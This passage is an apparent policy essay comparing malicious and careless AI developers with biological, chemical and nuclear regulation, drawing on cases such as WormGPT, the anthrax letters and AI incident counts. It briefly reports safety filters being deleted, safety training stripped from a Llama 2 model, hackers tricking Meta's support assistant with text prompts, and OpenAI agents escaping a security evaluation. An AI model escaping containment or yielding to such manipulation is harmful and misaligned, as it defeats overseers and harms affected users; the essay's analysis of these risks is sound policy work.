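This is a good reason to be sceptical of confident predictions about AI-assisted terrorism, but it is weaker evidence about what people could do with much better tools. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that AI may lower the barriers considerably. They add that a plot usually needs several people who all share an ideology that very few people hold. AI agents may make this less of an obstacle, since one person could give them work that would once have required recruits.

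### AI systems that people have built for harm

People have already built or modified AI systems for harmful purposes, though on a far smaller scale than Aum intended. In 2023 a programmer began selling access to WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that criminals could use to write scam emails and malware. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, a model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to download. The programmer closed the service that August, after a journalist identified him.

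*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of DeepNude, an app that altered photographs to make clothed people appear naked. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press coverage in 2019, but copies were already circulating. In 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 16 websites offering similar services. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months, so the harm was widespread even though no single image was catastrophic.

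The developers in these cases probably wanted money or attention. Many of them would therefore have acted with knowledge rather than purpose, which puts them just outside the malicious category. They were also easier to deter than Aum. The creators of WormGPT and DeepNude both stopped soon after the press noticed them, though others continued with similar products.

The known cases involving AI and mass killing are stunts and warnings. In April 2023 someone set up "ChaosGPT", an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. Its creator was an operator rather than a developer. A 2021 demonstration described by Anderljung and Hazell was more worrying. Two researchers altered a drug-discovery model to look for poisonous molecules. Within hours, the model, running on a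 2015 laptop, had listed more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and anyone who wanted to would still have needed the ingredients and the laboratory skill.

### Falling costs and downloadable models

None of these people could have trained a leading model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Aum's $1 billion, worth roughly $2 billion today, would have covered about three weeks of that. Much of the spending goes on serving customers, but the hardware is expensive whether it is used for that or for training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. A terrorist group would also struggle to hide a data centre of that size.

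Running a model is much cheaper, and the price is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $455 in three years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, which would still reduce the cost to between $1,000 and $8,000 in three years.

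These estimates don't mean that training a leading model is getting cheaper. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. A small group therefore falls further behind the leading labs every year, even as any fixed level of ability becomes more affordable. If a certain level is enough to help someone make a pandemic virus, the falling cost of reaching it matters more than the widening gap, unless defences improve just as quickly.

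Cheap computing helps a malicious group only if the group can get a suitable model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, they may reach home computers only about a year after they first appear. Developers could lengthen that delay by withholding such abilities from the models they release.

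### How one developer's carelessness arms another

A malicious developer who starts from someone else's model inherits most of the work that went into it. Removing the safeguards can be easy. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. Safety training is built in more deeply, but in 2023 researchers removed it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it.

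Theft and leaks have the same effect. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to its weights on the forum 4chan. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model.)

Releasing a model isn't careless in itself. GPT-J was too weak to be very dangerous. François and colleagues also cite the US cybersecurity agency, which describes a consensus that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. This argument is strongest for software flaws, which defenders can patch, and weaker for a model that could help design a pathogen, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a patch. Whether releasing such a model is careless or reckless depends on what the developer knew about the danger.

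Kallenborn and Ackerman expect safety standards to do little against terrorists, who can ignore them. That is true of a terrorist's own project, but a terrorist who needs another developer's model is limited by how well that developer protects it. Rules for careless developers therefore also defend against malicious ones.

The rules need to cover every developer with a dangerous model. Suppose ten labs each have one, and each lab has an independent 2% chance per year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then about 18% a year. If all ten labs halved their risk, it would fall to about 10%. If nine halved their risk but the tenth let its risk rise to 10%, the chance would still be about 18%.

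### Measures that can work against malice

Securing model weights barely affects ordinary customers, because they can use a model over the internet without having a copy. It mainly burdens the developer and outside researchers, who can study a model more thoroughly if they have its weights. The LLaMA leak shows that loose sharing fails, but there is much less evidence about how well strong security would hold against a determined group. Aum had followers in the police, so developers have reason to check employees as well as networks.

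**Customer checks** are another option. Aum bought equipment through companies it controlled. Some US suppliers became suspicious about why it wanted the goods, and some sales fell through, but other suppliers "did not ask the right questions or simply did not care", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Anderljung and Hazell think cloud companies and chip sellers probably already check customers against a US government list of restricted organisations, and could extend these checks to other people likely to misuse computing power.

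A determined buyer can evade customer checks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of AI chips to China through Malaysia. If checks can miss shipments on that scale, they could also miss a front company that rents enough chips for a small project. Applying checks only to large orders would spare most legitimate customers the paperwork and loss of privacy, but it would miss anyone who modifies a downloaded model at home. Customer checks therefore work best against large training runs.

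A developer can limit access to a finished model by keeping the weights private, filtering dangerous answers, recording who asked for them and suspending suspicious users. WormGPT, a chatbot based on an old, weak model, is indirect evidence that these limits make some difference, since criminals would have had little reason to pay for it if the best models had helped them freely.

Such limits also block some legitimate work. Anderljung and Hazell propose weighing the two effects by multiplying two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use, and the second measures how precisely the restriction targets misuse. If the product is greater than one, the restriction does more good than harm. Suppose a chemistry model receives a million legitimate requests, worth $10 each, and ten malicious ones, each with an expected harm of $100,000. The first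 ratio is then 0.1.

| Restriction | Harm prevented | Legitimate value lost | Product of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that stops 80% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones | $800,000 | $200,000 | 4 |
| Withdrawing the model | $1 million | $10 million | 0.1 |
| Withdrawing the model, if each malicious request had an expected harm of $10 million | $100 million | $10 million | 10 |

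The filter is clearly worth having, but withdrawing the model is worthwhile only if misuse would be far more harmful. Nobody knows the expected harm of a malicious request precisely, and the losses from restricting access can be hard to see. For example, academics who lose access to a model may not find its flaws. Anderljung and Hazell suggest an approval process for researchers who need restricted answers, such as people working on antidotes.

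The offences of attempt and conspiracy allow the police to intervene before anyone is hurt. Under the Model Penal Code, an attempt requires a substantial step towards the crime, and a conspiracy requires an agreement with another person. Training a model for a planned attack could count as a substantial step, but downloading one probably wouldn't. Someone who used AI agents in place of accomplices wouldn't have conspired with anybody, so prosecutors would have to prove an attempt.

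These offences depend on purpose, so they place almost no burden on legitimate users. The researchers who made the list of poisons built a system that looked like a weapon, and a ban on such systems could have made them criminals. A law against attempted murder would not have applied to them. In this part of the law, an intent-based approach protects useful research as well as punishing malice.

The main difficulty is finding a plot in time, which takes intelligence work. Kallenborn and Ackerman want governments to assign a unit or group of specialists to watch for people who seek existential harm. It would monitor terrorist groups with such aims, factions within other terrorist groups, and organisations that actively hold apocalyptic beliefs but haven't turned to terrorism. They acknowledge that monitoring the last category raises problems of free speech and religious freedom.

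Apocalyptic belief would also be a very poor filter. Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41% of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Almost none of them were planning to hurt anyone. Criminal conduct is a better guide. Aum escalated gradually, and Bleek argues from this that a firm response to a group's early crimes may prevent worse ones. By late 1990 Aum had committed land fraud and several killings, and the police could have pursued those crimes without judging the group's theology.

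## How biological, chemical and nuclear law treats intent

Laws on pathogens, poisons and reactors treat intent in different ways. Some rules depend on a material's intended use, others on who holds it or how dangerous it is. Criminal penalties often depend on the offender's state of mind.

| What the rule depends on | Example | The test in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Does the material have a peaceful justification? |
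| Person | US select agent rules | Does this individual belong to one of nine barred classes? |
| Hazard | Biosafety rules, nuclear reactor licences | Does the facility meet the safety requirements? |
| Mental state | Model Penal Code, section 220.2 | Did the offender act purposely, knowingly or recklessly? |

### Purpose: the weapons conventions

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The treaty took effect in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The ban covers only types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", according to the Red Cross (ICRC) overview *The Biological Weapons Convention*, and Article I doesn't name any pathogens. A state may therefore keep anthrax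 in a vaccine laboratory, but not enough to fill a warhead.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works in a similar way. It defines toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating a city's water supply but counts as a chemical weapon when put in a bomb.

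A major advantage of defining chemical weapons by their intended purpose is that the definition covers substances nobody has thought of yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine which chemicals are subject to verification. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but it still counted as a chemical weapon because the attackers intended to poison someone with it. States agreed to add Novichoks to the schedules the following year.

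Inspectors can't observe purpose directly, so the treaty also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with their claimed purpose. A few grams of nerve agent might be for testing gas masks, but several tonnes could not be. The treaty also limits each state to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, whatever the purpose.

Design is a weaker guide to purpose than quantity. The Red Cross overview describes a US view that the biological treaty bans equipment if its design shows that it could only have a hostile use, or that someone intended it to be capable of one. The overview comments that few items would meet these criteria. For example, a fermenter that grows a vaccine strain can also grow an agent for a weapon. Most AI models have more uses than a fermenter, so their design would usually reveal even less about their purpose.

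Both treaties bind states, which must then pass laws that apply to individuals. In the United States, knowingly possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon can lead to life in prison.

### Person: the select agent rules

"Select agents" are a few dozen pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola, that the US government considers especially dangerous. A federal statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 175b*, bars nine classes of people from possessing many of them:

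- people under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- people convicted of such a crime
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- people who are in the country illegally
- people whom a court has found mentally unfit or who have been committed to a mental institution
- most nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, and anyone acting for those governments
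- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- members and agents of terrorist organisations

Anyone in these classes who knowingly breaks the ban can go to prison for up to ten years, whatever they wanted the pathogen for.

Everyone else has to apply. The current rule, eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, bars access until the government has approved the person, following a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. Officials must refuse anyone in the nine classes. They may also refuse anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime or of knowing involvement with a violent organisation. Approval lasts at most three years, and applicants can appeal.

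Apart from membership of a terrorist organisation, the nine classes are proxies for whether someone wants to kill people, chosen partly because officials can check them in court, immigration and military records. They will exclude some harmless people. A scientist from Aum Shinrikyo with a clean record would also have passed, unless the authorities already knew that the cult was a terrorist organisation.

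Even so, the select agent rules avoid the worst problem with screening AI developers by intent, which is that a malicious developer who passed would face lighter rules. An approved scientist must still follow every safety and security requirement. If the check misses someone dangerous, the public is no worse off than it would be with no check, as long as the check doesn't make anyone less careful.

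Under the same statute, anyone who transfers a select agent can get up to five years in prison if they know, or have "reasonable cause to believe", that the recipient isn't registered. Prosecutors don't have to show that either party wanted to hurt anyone. A similar offence for AI could apply to a developer that gave the weights of a dangerous model to people it hadn't checked. It would be much harder to apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer never learns who downloads them.

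### Hazard: biosafety and reactor licences

Biosafety means protecting people from accidental exposure to a pathogen, for example by using a sealed cabinet with filtered air. Biosecurity means preventing people from stealing or misusing the pathogen, which is the main purpose of a locked freezer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) requires registered laboratories to do both. The two requirements are in adjacent sections of the same rules, which also cover training, inspections and a duty to report any theft, loss or release.

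Biosafety requirements rise with the danger of the work, from level 1 to level 4. A scientist who works with Ebola needs a level 4 laboratory even if her record is spotless, because a torn glove is equally dangerous whatever her intentions.

Nuclear licensing also starts from the hazard. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a licence for every commercial reactor, and applicants have to show that the plant will be safe. The Act also considers intent. Regulators can't grant a licence if they think it would be "inimical to the common defense and security". Someone who wilfully runs a reactor without a licence faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intended to injure the United States. This is close to the compromise described earlier for AI, in which everyone has the same duties and malice carries much heavier penalties.

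Nuclear operators must also prepare for deliberate harm by other people. They employ armed guards and screen their staff, but the regulations don't require them to design a plant to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. Defending against such an attack is the government's responsibility. AI law will need to divide responsibility in a similar way. A lab can reasonably be expected to stop a criminal gang from stealing its models, but probably not to stop a foreign intelligence service without help.

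### Penalty: causing and risking catastrophe

Section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code creates offences for catastrophes. It lists explosions, floods, poison gas and radioactive material, then adds "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". That phrase seems broad enough to cover an AI system that shut down a power grid. The penalties below are the Code's ordinary maximums. If people died, prosecutors could add homicide charges.

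| Conduct | Mental state | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a catastrophe | Purpose or knowledge | 10 years |
| Causing a catastrophe | Recklessness | 5 years |
| Creating a risk of catastrophe by dangerous means | Recklessness | 1 year |
| Failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or limit a catastrophe, despite a legal duty or having helped to cause the danger | Knowledge or recklessness | 1 year |

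The table doesn't include negligence, so a lab that forgot its safety tests would commit no offence under this section, even if a catastrophe followed.

Intent affects the maximum sentence most when no catastrophe has occurred. After a catastrophe, a malicious offender faces up to ten years and a reckless one up to five. Without one, the reckless offender faces at most one year, while someone who tried to cause a catastrophe still faces ten, because the Code punishes an attempt at this crime as severely as the completed crime. This makes sense for deterring attacks, but one year is a weak deterrent for the executives of a lab that stands to gain billions from a reckless release.

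States have changed the details of section 220.2. Pennsylvania makes reckless risk-taking a felony, according to FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe*. Maine's offence covers people who recklessly cause a catastrophe, and the Maine Legislature's *Causing a catastrophe* expressly includes the release of bacteria and viruses.

Prosecutors have used these laws against businesses as well as bombers. ELR's case summary *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985) reports that Pennsylvania's highest court upheld convictions for risking a catastrophe. The defendants had discharged large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. People normally dump waste to save money, and the offence didn't require any wish to poison the public. A company that released a dangerous model to save time on testing would be in a similar position if prosecutors could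 prove that it knew about the danger.

Regulatory offences remove the need for that proof. Britain created them in the nineteenth century to improve factory safety, because prosecutors could rarely prove what a factory owner was thinking. These offences can be harsh. In 1986 Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, upheld the conviction of a pharmacist who had supplied drugs on a forged prescription, although everyone accepted that the pharmacist was blameless.

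A later British case is closer to the problem of stolen AI models. The Empress Car Company kept a diesel tank in its yard with no lock on the tap. Someone, possibly a vandal, opened the tap, and the diesel ran into a river. In 1998 the House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the company was responsible when the leak resulted from an ordinary event, such as vandalism, but would not have been if it had resulted from an extraordinary one, such as a terrorist attack. On that reasoning, whether an AI lab had "caused" the harm done with its stolen model would depend partly on how common such thefts were.

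Canada has a gentler version. Since 1978 its courts have let people accused of most regulatory offences avoid conviction by proving they took reasonable care, and they have ruled that an offence can't carry a possible prison sentence unless it allows this defence. Krook's proposed strict liability offences for AI developers would be easier to justify if they followed the Canadian model. A lab would have to prove it had been careful, which is fair enough when it holds nearly all the evidence.

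### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters are a hard test for rules based on what work is for or who does it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, mailed them and acted alone. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. Ivins had created and maintained a flask of spores called RMR-1029, which investigators identified as the parent of the spores in the letters. Just before each mailing, he had worked alone late at night in the laboratory that held the flask, and he couldn't give a good reason for it. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

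The scientific evidence was weaker than the Justice Department suggested. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently. The committee could not determine how much skill the sender needed, or whether preparing the spores took days or months. It was not asked to assess the police evidence and took no view on anyone's guilt.

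If the FBI was right, only one employee had malicious intent. The laboratory itself would have passed a test of purpose, because it kept anthrax to develop vaccines, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows.

The person-based rules did no better. Congress barred the nine classes only after the letters, and Ivins still kept his access to the strain used in the attacks until November 2007, when the FBI searched his home. CBS News reports that the Army gave him a security clearance in 2004 and did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009. Most of the nine classes depend on an official record, such as a conviction, and Ivins seems to have had no such record until the last weeks of his life.

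Ivins did have a worrying psychiatric history. A court-authorised panel concluded that it should have kept him away from dangerous pathogens, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. He had named a former psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, but CBS News reports that background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. Better checks might therefore have stopped him, but it doesn't follow that a general test for future attackers exists. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed in a "bioterrorist profile", and very few people with a psychiatric history are dangerous.

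Investigators also suspected an innocent man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at Fort Detrick, knew how an attack by post might work and had prescriptions for the antibiotic used against anthrax. In 2002 the public learned that he was a person of interest. The antibiotic was consistent with treatment for an infection he had at the time, and investigators later established that he had never had access to the laboratory suites that held the flask. The government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million. A licensing office would have far less evidence than these investigators, who spent much of their seven years on the wrong man despite having a crime to work from and more than 10,000 witness interviews.

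Ivins had spent more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines. His programme was failing and the attacks revived it, which was allegedly his motive. Some of the letters told their readers to take penicillin, so he may have wanted to frighten people more than to kill them. This is uncomfortable for people who work on AI safety, because an AI researcher who staged an attack to prove that the technology was dangerous might be just as convinced that he was helping. A regulator who looked for hatred or an extreme ideology in such a researcher would find neither.

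After the letters, officials moved towards repeated checks. A federal panel recommended reassessing people who work with dangerous pathogens every three years instead of every five, according to Rutgers NJMS, a medical school, and three years is now the maximum interval. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes suitability assessment programmes that laboratories run for their own staff. AI labs could run similar programmes for employees who can copy model weights.

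### The Sverdlovsk leak

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, though witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. US analysts looked back through satellite images and intercepted signals and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site, according to the National Security Archive.

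Scientists led by Matthew Meselson of Harvard reached Sverdlovsk in 1992. They report in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had been blowing that way shortly before the outbreak. The immediate cause seems to have been that someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours.

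Brickley's profile of the biologist, *Matthew Meselson*, describes the anthrax leak as an accident in a weapons programme that broke an international agreement. The people who ran the programme were preparing to kill on a large scale, but they did not want to kill their neighbours. The treaty banned the programme because of its purpose but did nothing to stop the leak, which a filter would have stopped whatever the anthrax was for. Likewise, a criminal group that trained a model for extortion could lose control of it and do far more damage than the group had planned.

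Sverdlovsk also shows how easily a state can misdescribe its purpose. Officials at the military site later said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits. The convention has no inspection system, so other countries could not inspect the site. Outside scientists could not investigate there until 13 years later, after a change of government. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger on this point because it requires declarations and allows inspections.

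Manheim and Lewis (2022) point out in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* that illegal programmes have an extra reason to hide accidents, because admitting one would mean admitting a breach of the treaty. Honest scientists sometimes keep quiet about accidents too, because they fear being blamed even when they took every precaution.

### The CDC exposures

The staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who mishandled anthrax in 2014 were looking for a faster way to detect it. According to the CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, a scientist treated samples with a chemical on June 5 and ten minutes later put some of the material on a plate to check that nothing would grow. The rest stayed in the chemical. Nothing had grown on the plate after 24 hours, so staff moved the remaining samples to laboratories with weaker containment.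 On June 13 a scientist noticed bacteria growing on the plate.

*U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling* (Begley and Morgan, 2014) reports that more than 80 workers were potentially exposed. Nobody fell ill. The longer treatment had probably killed most or all of the anthrax, and the CDC later judged the risk to any individual to be very small or non-existent.

The CDC considered the overriding cause to be the lack of a reviewed and approved written plan for the experiment. The staff also used an unapproved sterilisation method, and a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked just as well. None of these failures involved bad intent, so testing the staff's purpose or character would not have prevented the accident, but a rule requiring an approved plan might have. Section 220.2 would have been little use afterwards, because there is no sign that the staff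 knew they were taking a serious risk.

A second investigation, by the Department of Agriculture, found problems that the CDC's own account had left out. Inspectors found keys in the supposedly locked refrigerators that held anthrax. The Associated Press' *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems* (2014) adds that staff may have used expired disinfectant in the clean-up, and that some workers waited five days for a medical examination. Even a public health agency with good reason to be careful overlooked these problems, so AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to investigate their own accidents.

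A rule requiring laboratories to lock their refrigerators protects against both accidents and theft, and a regulator can enforce it without deciding which danger is greater.

Good intentions didn't guarantee prompt reporting either. In a separate CDC incident involving contamination with the H5N1 flu virus, staff were slow to report partly because they didn't understand the reporting rules. A safe harbour helps when people are afraid to report, but these staff needed clearer instructions.

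### Where the comparison with AI fails

The three cases favour common safety and security rules for everyone who handles something dangerous, supplemented by checks on individuals. This approach is harder to apply to AI because software differs from anthrax in ways that affect how these rules work.

First, people can copy software perfectly and almost for free. A thief who wants anthrax has to take a living sample, keep it alive and grow more of it. Someone who steals model weights can send them around the world, and the original stays where it was, so nobody need notice a loss. Quantity also reveals nothing about purpose. Ten tonnes of nerve agent are clearly not for research, but one copy of a model is enough for a hospital or a terrorist. Tracing would be difficult too. Investigators narrowed the list of anthrax suspects because the spores carried distinctive mutations, whereas every copy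 of a file is identical unless the developer has marked each one. (Pathogens can copy themselves as well, of course, and in a pandemic they would need no help.)

Nuclear material seems a better comparison, but only for training leading models. Enriched uranium and the computing power needed for that training are both scarce and hard to hide, whereas running or modifying a finished model takes far less computing power.

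Second, AI has no short list of controlled materials. Officials can name the select agents, and a laboratory knows whether it has one. A general-purpose model might tutor schoolchildren and also be able to explain how to make a nerve agent, and its developer may learn this only by testing it, perhaps after release. For chemicals, the general purpose criterion makes a complete list unnecessary, but it would be less useful for AI because almost every general-purpose model has a peaceful use. It would cover a model plainly built for an attack. For other models, regulators would have to base rules on what a model can do, which means requiring tests before they know whether the model belongs on any list.

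The third difference, which may be the most serious, is that an AI agent can look for weaknesses in its containment, as OpenAI's agents did when they got out of a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Anthrax can escape through a missing filter, but it can't search for a way out. Biosafety rules are designed for hazards that don't plan, and biosecurity rules are designed for human adversaries. Even a developer with a peaceful purpose and an entirely trustworthy staff may therefore need security measures against the advanced agents it builds.

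## How much of the risk comes from carelessness and how much from malice

Separate rules for malicious developers would hardly be worth having if careless developers caused nearly all the danger, and safety tests for everyone else would achieve little if malicious developers caused nearly all of it. Researchers have tried to estimate each group's share using arithmetic, incident counts and surveys, but none of these methods measures it directly.

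### The arithmetic of accidents

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines a world of 10 billion people, 500 of whom have a button that would destroy civilisation. Each of the 500 has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. One person's chance of avoiding an accident is 99%, so the chance that all 500 avoid one is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066

The chance that somebody presses the button within the decade is then 99.3%. Torres concludes that error could be a greater threat than terror if such technologies became widely accessible.

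Multiplying the chances assumes that the accidents are independent, but accidents often share a cause. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody can press a button by mistake, and a 10% chance that a design fault gives every holder a 10% risk of doing so. Each person's overall risk is still 1%, but the chance of disaster falls to 10%. AI labs use many of the same training methods, so their accidents probably aren't fully independent either.

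The calculation also gives all 500 people equal access and equal carelessness. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

| Assumption | Chance of disaster in a decade |
|---|---|
| Torres's original | 99.3% |
| Only 50 people have a button | 39.5% |
| Only 5 people have a button | 4.9% |
| 500 people, each with a 0.01% risk | 4.9% |
| 50 people with a 10% risk, 450 with none | 99.5% |
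| A shared design fault, as above | 10% |

How unevenly carelessness is spread makes almost no difference to the risk if the average stays the same. The number of people with access matters far more, and so far only a few developers can train the most powerful models.

If each of the 500 people had a 1% chance of pressing the button on purpose, the chance that at least one would press it would again be 99.3%. Torres's conclusion therefore depends on each person being more likely to press it by accident than on purpose. That seems reasonable for 500 people chosen at random, but people who wanted to destroy the world would try hard to get a button. If one of the 500 were certain to press it, the other 499 could not reduce the risk by being careful.

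Torres also compares two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly everyone has access to weapons that could destroy the world, but everyone is peaceful. In the other, only a quarter of the population can use the single such weapon, but the people are psychopaths. Torres considers the second world riskier, but concedes that making people more peaceful might not prevent accidents, because moral character seems unrelated to avoiding mistakes. Screening AI developers for good intentions would have the same limitation.

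### Counting incidents

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. They concentrated on 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because they wanted to know whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI later causes.

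A language model read the records and press articles on each incident and answered a list of questions, including whether the harm came from the system's intended use. It first identified the purpose the provider gave for the system. Harm was "within purpose" if someone was using the system for that purpose, even if the system made a mistake or was badly designed. It was misuse if someone used the system for something else, in which case the model also recorded whether the misuser was the organisation running the system, a user, or a third party such as a fraudster. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's.

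These labels don't distinguish careless developers from malicious ones. If a company sells an app for making fake nude images of real people and a customer uses it to make one, the harm is labeled "within purpose." If a malicious developer built an AI system for an attack and used it as planned, the harm would apparently get the same label as bad advice from a medical chatbot.

The paper sorts incidents by type of harm but doesn't give totals for intended use and misuse. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the smaller sample of 1,901, while the share for AI system safety and failures rises from 13% to 30%. The shares differ mainly because the records don't identify who provided or ran the system in 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious cases, so those cases drop out of the smaller sample. The smaller sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked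 to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

Allmendinger and colleagues note that in most of the fraud cases, a user or third party misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The company that built the system may have been careless about misuse, but it wasn't trying to defraud anyone, so neither 43% nor 8% is the share due to malicious developers.

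Some incidents involve both malice and carelessness. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account. The hackers acted deliberately, and Meta had released an assistant that they could fool with simple text prompts. The study assigns each incident only one type of harm. It classifies this one as a security vulnerability, which it groups with system failures rather than malicious use.

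The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview* tests for intent more directly, using reports from one of the same databases. Its language model tagged about half the incidents as intentional. The vast majority of those in the malicious category were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

A set of 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database's own site splits slightly differently, with 560 unintentional (57%), 416 intentional (42%) and 12 unclear. An incident counts as intentional if the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone wanted the harm, and the goal doesn't have to be a person's. Only 281 of the 988 incidents are attributed mainly to humans and 8 to neither humans nor AI, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have had an AI system as their main cause.

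Very few of the 988 incidents resemble a catastrophe. Of the 283 cases of malicious use, 193 were fraud or targeted manipulation and 84 were disinformation or surveillance, which leaves six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Of the 261 AI safety failures, 253 were systems that did their job badly, which leaves eight for all other failures, including systems that pursued goals of their own. These fourteen cases are a weak basis for dividing the risk of catastrophe between malice and carelessness.

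*The AI risk repository* counts risks that people have written about, whether or not they have happened. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classes 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The intent behind the rest is unclear. The even split shows that people who write about AI risk pay similar attention to both kinds, but the repository doesn't measure how likely or severe any risk is. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the repository grew from about 770 risk categories in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025. It grew because researchers added more frameworks, so the growth doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous.

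### What experts and the public expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about future risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

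There were 24 types of risk, and the experts rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once on the assumption that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

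| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | With pragmatic precautions | Does it require malice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | No, it also covers misalignment and accidents |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Yes, in that someone deliberately uses AI as a weapon |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | No, it covers inadvertent falsehoods |

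Adding up these figures wouldn't give the share of risk due to malice, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. The weapons category also combines state weapons programmes, which may develop their own AI, with lone attackers who use ordinary tools. But the experts clearly considered neither deliberate nor unintended harm negligible, which is some evidence against a law that ignores one of them.

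When the experts assumed "pragmatic" precautions, their risk estimate fell by more than half for competitive dynamics and by about two-fifths for weapons and cyberattacks. This fits the economic argument that careless developers respond better to rules than malicious people do. The support is weak, though, because the study left the precautions largely undefined and the experts may have imagined different policies.

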